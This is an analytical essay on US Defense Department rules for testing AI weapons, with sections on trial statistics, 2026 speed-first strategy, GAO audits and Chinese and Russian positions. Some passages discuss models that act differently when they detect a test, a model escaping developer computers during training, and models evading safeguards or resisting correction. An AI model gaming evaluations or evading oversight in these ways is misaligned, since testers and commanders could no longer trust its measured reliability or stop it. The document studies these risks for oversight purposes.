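The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out detailed procedures for operational testing of AI under *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which governs operational testing across the Department. The manual divides a network's data into four sets. Developers train the network on the first set and use the second, drawn from the same population, to check its learning and adjust its settings. Developers and testers share the third set to assess the finished network. Testers withhold the fourth from the developers. It must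 have no examples in common with the other three and must include unfamiliar conditions, which for the tank hunter might mean snow or burning vehicles. Without this separation, a network could score well on pictures its developers had tuned it to recognise but still be poor at distinguishing tanks from tractors.

Testers also need measures that suit the task. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 are tanks. The network flags 60 vehicles, and 45 of those really are tanks. The manual names three measures, which give very different impressions of this result:

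- recall, the share of the tanks that the network found: 45 / 50 = 90 per cent;
- precision, the share of flagged vehicles that were tanks: 45 / 60 = 75 per cent;
- accuracy, the share of all vehicles that it classified correctly: (45 + 935) / 1,000 = 98 per cent.

Even with 98 per cent accuracy, a quarter of the drone's targets would be something other than a tank. A network that never flagged anything would still be 95 per cent accurate.

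Developmental testing helps engineers find faults while they can still fix them cheaply. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) offers advice on this testing, and the Department of Defense (2025) issued a companion guidebook for autonomous systems. Comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components, according to the department's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*. Ten conditions, such as light, weather and camouflage, with five settings each, produce almost 10 million combinations. Testers can run fewer tests by covering every pair of settings instead of every full combination, but then they may miss a fault that appears only when three or four conditions coincide.

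In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the drone under realistic conditions. Under the Department of Defense's manual, testers assess how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including outside the conditions it was built for. They also check whether users notice unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. These assessments test predictability directly, since it depends partly on what the soldier understands.

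Under the manual, testers examine the network inside the complete drone, because compressing a network to fit a small onboard computer may change how it behaves. They also attack it by poisoning its data or disguising targets. CNAS (2025) cautions that technical scores may not correlate directly with performance in operations, so the field trials are still needed after a good result on stored images.

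### Second approval and service

Before the Army can field the drone, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time joined by the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. Plans were enough for the earlier approval, but trials must now have shown that trained soldiers can exercise judgement over the weapon and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The reviewers also need a completed legal review and a working system for monitoring the drone in service.

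The directive gives reviewers no numerical threshold. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and it explicitly rejects reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking. Most officers would find that sensible, but it means the strictness of the process depends on what reviewers are willing to accept, which outsiders cannot see. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, cited a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through senior review. In January 2023 a Department official declined to tell campaigners whether any had. The armed forces may have built only exempt weapons, or the reviews may have been secret.

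If the Army later retrains the network to recognise a new type of tank, engineers must check that the critical safety features still work and test any new operating state that the drone's software can enter. Some changes call for another operational test of the whole drone. If the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from those already approved, the drone goes back through both senior reviews. Using it against radar trucks would probably count as a substantial change, but a modest retraining is harder to judge.

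In October 2026, the Department of War told the services not to repeat a weapons safety review of a counter-drone system unless a material change created a new risk, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. This is reasonable when engineers can tell which changes are material. That is harder with a neural network, because a small adjustment for one purpose can alter its behaviour elsewhere.

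An AI may also have written some of the drone's software. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes a Pentagon instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that treats AI-generated code as "unverified input". A human must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function that matters for safety or security. Each part of the Department must also verify performance benchmarks before it deploys an AI capability, and monitor them afterwards.

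Once the drone is in service, the main thing to watch for is drift, which occurs when the images it captures become less like those it was trained on. For instance, the enemy might repaint its tanks. The manual requires testers to make it possible to detect drift promptly, and to support safeguards such as automatic alerts and a way to restore an earlier version.

### Who has to follow the rules

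Instructions and manuals set out what programmes must do, and guidebooks explain how, according to a presentation by CSIAC (2025), one of the Department's information centres.

| Document | Status inside the Department | Who can make exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binding | The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need |
| Ethical principles (2020) | Binding on AI in weapons, through the directive | The directive provides no waiver |
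| Six tenets (2021) | The Deputy Secretary's instructions for applying the principles | The Department's leaders can replace them |
| Manual 5000.101 (2024) | Binding | The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves deviations for systems on the office's oversight list |
| Guidebooks (2025) | Guidance | Programmes can depart from them without a waiver |

The Deputy Secretary's waiver covers only the two senior reviews, so the directive's testing requirements still apply. The Department wrote nearly all of these rules and can rewrite them. But Congress has required by law that major weapons programmes complete operational testing before full-scale production.

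In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues argue that no binding standards govern how states design, validate or deploy military AI. That claim is too strong for the United States if internal directives count as binding. Their complaint that existing frameworks lack concrete metrics is stronger, because the US directive never defines what makes a weapon sufficiently reliable.

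The directive may be about to change. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update it, with a review every year after that. The White House said one aim was to ensure that the Department adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) adds that fielded systems should be "robust, steerable, controllable". In the same memorandum, the administration told the Department to adopt AI faster. No revised directive appears to be public. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the Department would prevent friendly fire under a new version. Gallego (2026) also warned that a hasty rewrite might shorten testing and review.

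Britain's rules cover a wider range of systems. The Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), applies to AI throughout defence, including logistics and office software. Its first part is a directive that ministry staff must follow. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks and apply five principles throughout a system's life: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. Riskier projects need more senior approval. The ministry imposes requirements on its suppliers through their contracts.

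NATO's members adopted six principles of responsible use in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The principles are a political commitment by the member states and the alliance, and each country has to turn them into its own tests because NATO does not license members' drones. The governability principle closely follows the American version, including the disengagement or deactivation of systems that show unintended behaviour. Allies can evidently agree on what they want from a controllable system, but no rival has joined the commitment. All three sets of rules leave enforcement to the states and organisations that adopted them.

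### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the Army decides that the drone must attack the wrong object on fewer than 1 in 100 missions. Let p be the true chance of failure on each mission. If the missions are independent of one another, the chance that n of them in a row succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want a trial so long that a drone with a failure rate of 1 in 100 or worse would get through it cleanly at most 5 per cent of the time:

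(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − p) is negative, gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.01 this is −2.9957 / −0.01005, or 298.07, so the testers need 299 trials without a failure. In the last column of this table, we assume that a test range can run 20 realistic trials a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Time at 20 trials a day |
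|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 150 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 4 years |

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a drone's failure rate is below a small value p, testers need about 3 / p trials without a failure, so ruling out a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100 takes 299 trials if no failures are allowed, or 473 if the testers decide beforehand to tolerate one. Even a drone that errs on average only once in 1,000 missions has a 26 per cent chance of failing the 299-trial test.

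This method cannot practically demonstrate very low failure rates. Meeting Tegmark's jet engine standard, a failure rate below 0.0001 per cent per hour, would take about 3 million hours without a failure to demonstrate, or roughly 340 years for a single engine. Engine makers can claim such rates because they also know how the parts wear out and break, but nobody yet has comparable knowledge of neural networks.

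The formula also depends heavily on the missions being independent. If the Army flies 299 missions at only ten sites, and the site alone determines whether the drone fails, it has only ten independent trials. Flying them all without a failure would then rule out only failure rates above about 26 per cent.

### General-purpose models

The calculation at least makes sense for the tank hunter, because the drone has one task and testers can invent realistic missions for it. The Department's principle that AI should be reliable depends on tasks being limited in this way, since it calls for testing within "explicit, well-defined uses". A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that testers cannot list them all and so cannot draw a fair sample, and experts may disagree about whether an answer was a failure.

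The Department of Defense's manual acknowledges this limit. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types until test procedures for them mature. Both named exclusions apply to Claude, which is generative AI that its developer refined partly by reinforcement learning. Such models are still subject to some testing requirements. The directive's requirements apply to any AI inside a weapon, and Crowell & Moring, a law firm, lists security and reliability tests among the duties in NSPM-11. But the Department's most detailed operational test rules do not cover the kind of AI that most worries people like Aguirre.

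Conditions in the field can also differ from those in the test. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine a weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe. Repeated tuning there could make it worse in tropical settings, even though its training data included them. If 5 per cent of real missions take place in snow and the system fails half the time in snow, it fails on at least 2.5 per cent of all missions, yet it could still have a perfect test record if the tests included no snow.

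A general-purpose model working as an agent is also harder to test because it may take many steps to finish one task. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of a serious error, a task of 100 independent steps has a 63 per cent chance of at least one. Passing 299 single-step trials is therefore weak evidence of how the model would handle a whole operation.

A run of 2,995 trials without a failure is evidence about one set of weights with one set of tools, so testers cannot simply carry the count over when a supplier delivers a replacement. Automated tests can put thousands of questions to a new model overnight, but exercises with real staff take longer. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy allows 30 days for deploying new commercial models. In that time, a team running 20 exercises a day could complete 600, which, with no failures, would support a claim of fewer than about 1 failure in 200.

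A system may also behave differently during a test than in the field. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them, which regulators exposed in 2015. Engineers wrote that deception into the software, but a language model could acquire a similar habit from training without anybody intending it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during safety tests that it thought it was being tested. A model that notices a test won't necessarily behave differently, but testers can no longer assume that its failure rate is the same in the test as in the field. Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Only about 300 of 2,995 clean trials then provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, so the testers can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 or higher, instead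 of 1 in 1,000 or higher. If the model recognises every test, the trials can't rule out any failure rate in the field.

These calculations suggest an answer to Judge Lin's question. A hidden bias that affects 1 prompt in 10,000 has about a 74 per cent chance of going undetected in 2,995 randomly chosen tests. Testers can do far better by searching for a particular bias, but only if they know roughly what to look for.

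### Systems still in training

When a tank-hunting AI system has passed every stage, its commander has useful evidence that, in conditions like those of the trials, this version fails less often than a stated rate and its operators understand it reasonably well. The commander also knows that the methods for stopping it worked when the testers tried them.

Little of that evidence can exist while a model is in training, because its weights keep changing and it may have no users, interface or mission to test it with. Developers can pause and examine an intermediate version, but new abilities may appear later in the run, as GPT-4's makers found. Even under the governability principle, the promised ability to deactivate AI covers only "deployed systems". If a model could do harm during training, for example by breaking out of the developer's computers, a test before fielding would come too late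 to prevent it.

The manual also allows developers to repeat training and testing until a model reaches the required performance. A training limit would have to stop this process when the model became too capable to control. Performance tests are poorly suited to that purpose, because greater ability generally makes a system more likely to pass them. An agreement on training could still borrow the Pentagon's use of independent testers, tests that developers never see, and senior approval in two stages. It would need to add a test for dangerous abilities and move the first approval from the start of formal development to before the training run.

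## Do these requirements hold when speed is at stake?

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently oversees field trials of major weapons, lost about half its posts in 2025. An agreement on training might borrow its methods. The office dates from the 1980s, when its founders worried that the services were testing weapons inadequately and that Congress was not getting the information it needed, according to a statement from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025).

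On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's test office to drop every function that was redundant or not required by law, and limited it to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. A defence official told DefenseScoop that 82 civilians and 12 military staff had worked there. The order therefore cut 52 per cent of all posts and 63 per cent of civilian posts. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counts the office's senior leader separately, so it gives 46 remaining posts instead of 45. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025). An August letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites a USNI News report that the test office's budget would fall by 80 per cent.

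Hegseth also cited speed, writing that the functions he was cutting affected the Department's ability to "rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems". Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that former senior defence officials granted that the cut might get weapons into service sooner, but warned that the Pentagon could lose independent oversight.

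The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results a year later. According to its report *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the testing office lost many of the officers who assess individual programmes and now has less capacity to oversee testing across 173 weapon programmes. It also shortened the list of programmes it oversees, for several reasons.

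The services still run their own trials, and the law still requires operational testing of major weapons. But fewer outsiders now check the work, and they may miss some programmes entirely. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether it needs to require oversight of classified programmes and of those on the "middle tier", a faster route for prototypes and urgent purchases. A small drone with new software could easily take that route.

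### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth applied the same reasoning to AI in the strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. He called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and told the Department to become an "AI-first" force. He launched seven "pace-setting projects", each under a single leader. One, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Another, GenAI.mil, offers commercial models to three million military and civilian staff.

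The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, together with slow contracting, hiring and data sharing. A Barrier Removal Board, overseen by the under secretary for research and engineering, meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Statute requires operational testing of major weapons, so the board cannot waive it, but most of the other requirements for the tank-hunting drone come from the Department's own rules, including Directive 3000.09 and the testing manual. Hegseth did not explain whether the board could now waive the directive's senior reviews, as the Deputy Secretary can in urgent cases. He also did not tell the board to publish its waivers, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much it has waived.

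In a speech that month, Hegseth said that the Department now treated barriers such as test and evaluation as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He applied the term to tests that delay a system, whereas a test officer would normally apply it to an untested one.

The strategy orders the Chief Digital and AI Officer, who leads the Department's work on AI, to make it possible to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It does not oblige a unit to use every new model, but suppliers have a strong reason to meet the deadline because the strategy makes meeting it a primary criterion for buying models.

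People who work on AI safety have paid most attention to Hegseth's instruction to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment". If he meant it as AI researchers do, he was telling the Department to tolerate systems whose aims differ somewhat from those of their users. He may instead have meant agreement among offices. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports that he used a similar line in his speech just after complaining about staffing and committee cycles that last months or years. In the memo, the sentence comes between remarks on learning speed and an order to measure how quickly projects deploy, which fits either reading. The sentence is too ambiguous to prove that the Pentagon has knowingly accepted misaligned AI, and the orders on testing are better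 evidence of its priorities.

The Department's performance measures also affect whether these requirements hold. Officials must track how fast each priority project deploys, how much people use AI systems and what effect the systems have on missions. They rank a wider group of AI projects by "speed and impact", and future funding depends mainly on the measures of use and effect. These measures could reward reliability indirectly, since an unreliable system might score badly on mission impact. But the strategy sets no target for failure rates or for how quickly an operator can stop a system. If a project leader spends an extra month on rare failures, the delay will appear in the next monthly report, but the benefit may never show up.

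In the same memo, Hegseth was much stricter about obedience. The memo contains the "any lawful use" clause at the centre of the dispute with Anthropic, and it rules out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. The Department thus insisted more firmly on deciding how a model may be used, while making it easier to field one with less proof of how it will behave. This is a serious difficulty for the argument about restraint, because the Department relaxed its requirements for assurance, which commanders and safety advocates both want against a system that resists correction.

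### An audit of ten projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, gives an unusual view of how the Pentagon's own principles work in real projects. The auditors selected ten parts of the Department, including military services and defence agencies, and surveyed an official in each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target-recognition software and AI agents.

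Six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their project in an operational environment, KJZZ reports. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the six tenets of responsible AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) words this last result more strongly, reporting that none of the requirements in those four cases matched the tenets. Most of the ten, however, had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets.

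GAO's survey covered only ten projects, fewer than 3 per cent of the 378 uses of AI the Department had counted by February 2026. Four of the ten had unaligned requirements. If GAO had chosen the projects at random, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share would run from about 12 to 74 per cent. GAO did not choose the projects at random, so even that range may not hold for the Department as a whole.

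Some answers are also hard to interpret. A team that identified risks may be doing its job well, and the four teams that reported none may be more worrying. Some projects were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know how monitoring will work. The survey has no comparable figures from before January 2026, so it can't show that the new strategy weakened anything.

GAO also found, independently of its sample of projects, that the Responsible AI Division, which supports the tenets across the Department, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while their office was being reorganised. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Department's 2022 plan for responsible AI remained incomplete in April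 2026.

A working council that was supposed to help solve such problems stopped meeting in late 2024 and resumed only in August 2025. Four parts of the Department said they had run into difficulties in the meantime that closer cooperation could have eased. The council lapsed before Hegseth took office, so his drive for speed cannot be the whole explanation. A force can also neglect its safeguards because the same few people have too much to do, and officials blamed the lapse on other work, including writing guidance on generative AI.

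The tenets also carry less weight than a formal Pentagon instruction. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day". ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the Department accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage. Hiring staff would be better evidence of its commitment than accepting the recommendations.

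### How jamming makes autonomy attractive

The war in Ukraine shows how a commander who values control can still have a sound military reason to give some of it up. Bureaucratic impatience therefore explains only some of the pressure to relax these requirements.

Both armies there use large numbers of small attack drones, and both jam the radio links that connect them to their pilots. A pilot who loses the video feed during the final approach often misses. Developers have responded with software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and steers the drone for the last part of the flight. Such a drone would count only as semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09, but it is still less interruptible, since the pilot may be unable to call it off after the link fails.

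The incentive can become strong, as this example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones. A pilot with a working link hits the target 80 per cent of the time, but a purely remote-controlled drone hits nothing once the enemy jams it. With lock-on software, half of the jammed drones still hit the right target, but one in ten hits something else.

| Share of drones jammed | Correct hits without the software | Correct hits with it | Wrong objects hit by the software |
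|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 64 | 74 | 2 |
| 60 per cent | 32 | 62 | 6 |
| 90 per cent | 8 | 53 | 9 |

In every row, the software adds five correct hits for each wrong one, so its accuracy does not change, but the unit loses more by refusing it as jamming increases. With little jamming, a cautious commander can refuse the software and lose about a seventh of the unit's hits. Under heavy jamming, refusal leaves the unit with almost no working weapon. The enemy's jamming therefore strongly influences how much autonomy a commander will accept, and a rule that officers respected in peacetime may seem unworkable after a month of fighting.

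The next step would be to let the drone choose its own target, as the tank hunter does. The reason would be much the same, since a drone that loses contact before its pilot has found a target is otherwise wasted. This would probably cause more errors, because the software would have to tell a tank from a tractor without help.

Both armies have also found a way to resist jamming without handing the decision to software. Some of their drones trail a long fibre-optic cable that carries the pilot's commands and the video picture, so jammers cannot block them. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag, but soldiers evidently value a working link to the weapon enough to accept these drawbacks, up to a point. They also accept autonomy most readily for a narrow task lasting a few seconds, which is very different from handing a campaign to an AI system that might resist its commander.

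### Counter-drone weapons and a new command

The threat from drones has also changed how the Pentagon weighs delay. On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons. Commanders must now consider the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. Lawyers have ten days to review a weapon once they have the information they need. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force in charge of defence against drones.

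Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. The corrections mostly concerned which lawyers handle the reviews. "Protection against the threat of drones will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions," Hegseth wrote. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

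Considering the harm from delay is sensible. While waiting three months for a perfect jammer, a base commander may lose aircraft to cheap drones. But the memo may also change which decision is safest for an official's career. Under the memo, refusing a request creates a signed record that superiors will see within weeks, whereas the harm from approving a poor system may appear much later, if at all.

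The memo still keeps several conditions. Interim approvals are for systems whose tests point to low or manageable risk, and Hegseth counts buying or delivering a system as a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely. The memo also concerns defensive equipment, some of which only detects or jams drones. The Pentagon was already more willing to accept automation in this field, as the exemptions in Directive 3000.09 show. The memo is good evidence of how Hegseth treats urgent threats, but much weaker evidence of what he would accept from a general-purpose model.

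Two days after signing it, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. It would be the 12th combatant command, one of the top-level headquarters that direct US forces. The new command could raise or lower demand for control. Its commander would have an interest in larger budgets for autonomous weapons and fewer obstacles to using them, but would also have to explain to Congress why a drone had attacked the wrong target, and so might want better tests. Which interest matters more will depend on the missions and authority the Pentagon gives the command.

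### Does testing slow an army down?

In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Jordan Kane and Hamza Chaudhry (2026) dispute that testing and speed are at odds. They support much of the Pentagon's effort to clear away old rules and consider it long overdue, but they object that the Department has not built the capacity to evaluate what it now buys so quickly. If nobody knows how a model fails, operators learn not to trust it and work around it. Delivering a model to a unit in 30 days does not make the unit faster if the model then goes unused.

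Kane and Chaudhry also argue that the advantage in this race goes to the force that integrates a technology most broadly, and that being first to field the most advanced system matters less. Broad use requires training, policy and testing, so time spent on them is part of adopting AI. The record of the pace-setting projects gives this view some support. They report that initial demonstrations were due in July 2026, but that the Department missed the deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status by mid-August. This suggests that ordering faster work is not enough to produce a working system, though they do not establish that poor testing caused the delay.

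Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that the Pentagon should treat responsible AI as "the same as operationally effective AI". According to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), GAO issued 13 recommendations on weapons testing in December 2025, and it wanted better test policies partly so that troops would receive weapons sooner. Early testing can save time if it finds a fault before mass production.

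This reply works best for faults that users notice. A soldier will soon stop using a translation tool that garbles every tenth sentence. But if a planning model makes a grave error once in 1,000 uses, an operator who uses it 100 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing one, and so will probably come to trust it. Kane and Chaudhry themselves recognise that people can defer too much to a model that writes fluently and supplies exact coordinates. Distrust and overtrust can coexist in the same force, but only distrust keeps a badly tested system out of use.

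Wartime experience also complicates their case. By their account, US Central Command used Claude through Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. The software generated and prioritised roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and US forces carried out 13,000 strikes over 38 days. Commanders evidently did not wait for the Department to finish building its evaluation system. But these figures measure how much the system produced and don't include an error rate, so they cannot show whether the commanders' trust was justified.

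The rare and hidden failures that most worry safety advocates are therefore the ones that ordinary use is least likely to eliminate. Someone with the staff and authority to find them has to look for them deliberately before an operation. In May 2026, the number of companies the Department had cleared to supply frontier AI to its most highly classified networks rose from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry found no matching growth in evaluation staff, infrastructure or legal capacity. They add that the presidential memorandum of June, NSPM-11, makes assurance one of its four pillars but neither names an office to provide it nor directs money to it.

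### Demand from Congress

Members of Congress from both parties have continued to ask for stronger oversight. At a hearing in May 2025, Don Bacon, a Republican representative, complained that the Pentagon had "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". The House and Senate armed services committees each included AI provisions in their versions of the defence bill for fiscal year 2026. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, the provisions called for governance frameworks and for teams to manage and assess models, but also directed the Department to integrate more commercial AI.

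Military Times reports that on 21 September 2026 the Democratic senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote that recent events had increased their concern about agencies putting rapid adoption ahead of "effective governance". Their letter does not bind the Pentagon. A Senate bill from Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would go further, as Vincent (2026) reported on 8 October in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

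The bill covers companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more from the Department, subject to some other conditions. The Secretary would have 180 days to issue reporting rules. Companies would have to disclose their security practices, who can access a model's weights, and any known cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted autonomously without a prompt. They would have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate. They would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovering it, and a serious vulnerability or worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding that the problem was material.

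The list matches safety advocates' concerns more closely than most of the Pentagon's test rules do. A model that evades its safeguards or acts without instructions is showing early signs of a loss of control, and the company that trained it is likely to see them first. The bill would give the Department a way to learn about such signs without relying on its own trials.

The bill's two sponsors have somewhat different reasons for supporting it. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails", which could have catastrophic consequences for national security. Banks stressed insider threats, theft by adversaries and the need to keep America's advantage in AI. A senator who wants America to stay ahead in AI can thus support close monitoring of the companies developing it. The bill would require those companies to report dangerous behaviour,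 but this requirement would not stop them from training a more capable model.

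## Do rival powers share this interest, and what have they agreed?

Almost all the evidence so far about what armed forces want from AI comes from the United States and its allies. The argument for restraint holds only if their rivals also want AI they can control. China matters most, because its AI companies are the closest competitors to American ones. Russia is weaker in AI, but it has a vast nuclear arsenal and can block any negotiation that requires consensus.

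### Why Beijing wants obedient systems

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Chinese Communist Party. Xi Jinping leads the PLA as chairman of the Central Military Commission, and political officers share authority with unit commanders. In 1938 Mao Zedong set the rule that the Party must command the gun and the gun must never command the Party. A weapon that nobody can control would break that rule, just as a mutinous general would. Beijing sees the security risks of AI as risks to the Party's rule as well as to international security, according to an assessment of the US-China talks published in 2026 by War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy website.

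The PLA also tends to give junior officers less freedom than armies that profess mission command. An American colonel who is used to lieutenants working out the details might accept a machine that does the same, but a Chinese colonel who accepted one might be giving it more freedom than his own officers have.

But leaders who distrust their officers can find AI more attractive. Xi has removed many senior generals since 2023, and obedient AI would let a few leaders in Beijing direct the army without relying on so many officers. The Party's command of the army is therefore a reason for it to want AI that obeys it, and a government could act on that reason by building very powerful systems and controlling them tightly. This is an inference from how the Party runs the army, and Chinese leaders may reason differently.

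Militaries' desire for speed works against careful control. The PLA has sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA. In a hypothetical operation with 20 consecutive decisions, an officer who takes three minutes to check each recommendation would need an hour, while software that takes five seconds per decision would finish in under two minutes. Keeping the officer in the sequence would therefore give up most of the speed the software offers. Liao warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions people must keep. He added that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

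The Pentagon faces much the same conflict. That makes a shared interest in control more plausible, but it also means both armies have the same reason to compromise on control.

### China's public positions

In a 2018 paper for the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons, China listed five features that define a lethal autonomous weapon:

- it is lethal;
- no human takes part at any stage of its operation;
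- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills without regard to conditions or targets;
- it learns from its surroundings and extends its own abilities beyond what people expected.

A weapon that nobody can stop and that outgrows its makers' expectations is close to what safety advocates fear, but China's definition covers only weapons that have all five features at once. The imagined tank-hunting drone would fall outside it because a soldier chooses the search area and the kind of target. Hardly any army would want a weapon that met the definition, so armies would lose very little by giving it up.

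Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) lists China among 40 countries that wanted new law on fully autonomous weapons, but notes that China supported a ban only on using them. China would have remained free to develop them. It has thus been willing to discuss limits on use while keeping its freedom at the development stage, where a limit on training AI would apply.

In December 2021 China published a wider position paper on military AI, warning that the technology could deepen strategic miscalculation, escalate conflicts and upset the balance between powers. China also asked states to keep weapons under human control and to make sure that people could suspend them at any time. As written, this is a stronger demand for interruptibility than the Pentagon's directive, which allows for weapons that nobody can reach once jamming has cut the link. But the paper is a diplomatic document and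 creates no duty for the PLA.

China may also have reasons to favour restraint that have little to do with its army. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, it called for restrictions on AI and close cooperation on safety, while the American representative rejected global governance of the technology. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said the opposing position would help certain major powers keep their technological superiority through monopoly, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). A country that is behind in AI gains from rules that slow the leader, whether or not it fears losing control of its own systems.

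Chinese scholars do discuss that fear. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, which appeared on the website of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), Xiao Qian wrote that the fragmentation of the global technology ecosystem increases the risk of fiercer competition and of losing control over how AI develops. Another CISS article recommends that the US-China dialogue begin with misuse by non-state actors, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, and places the malfunction of advanced AI in a separate category. Starting with misuse probably appeals partly because both governments can work against terrorists and criminals without admitting that they might lose control of their own AI.

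Open sources leave large gaps in what outsiders know about how China tests military AI. China appears to have published no counterpart to the Pentagon's testing manual, and no independent body audits its military AI projects as GAO does in the United States. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often Chinese commanders have rejected systems as unreliable, or what failure rate the PLA accepts. Beijing's position papers present what it wants other governments to hear, and scholars' articles are limited to what Chinese institutions are willing to print, so neither can establish whether the PLA tests its systems rigorously or rushes them into service.

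### Russia's refusals

Russia has been the most consistent opponent of international rules on autonomous weapons. When the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved its first resolution on the subject in 2023, Russia voted against it, saying the resolution would undermine the expert group already working in Geneva (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). But in November 2026 Russia also opposed a binding agreement in Geneva, so its objection can't be only about the venue.

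That same month, a committee approved Russia's own AI resolution by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The resolution calls for developing countries to have wider access to AI and warns against a few companies and states monopolising it. CNews reports that the text explicitly excludes military use. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

Russian officers presumably want obedient weapons as much as any other officers do, but the votes show that Moscow does not want other states to turn this preference into rules.

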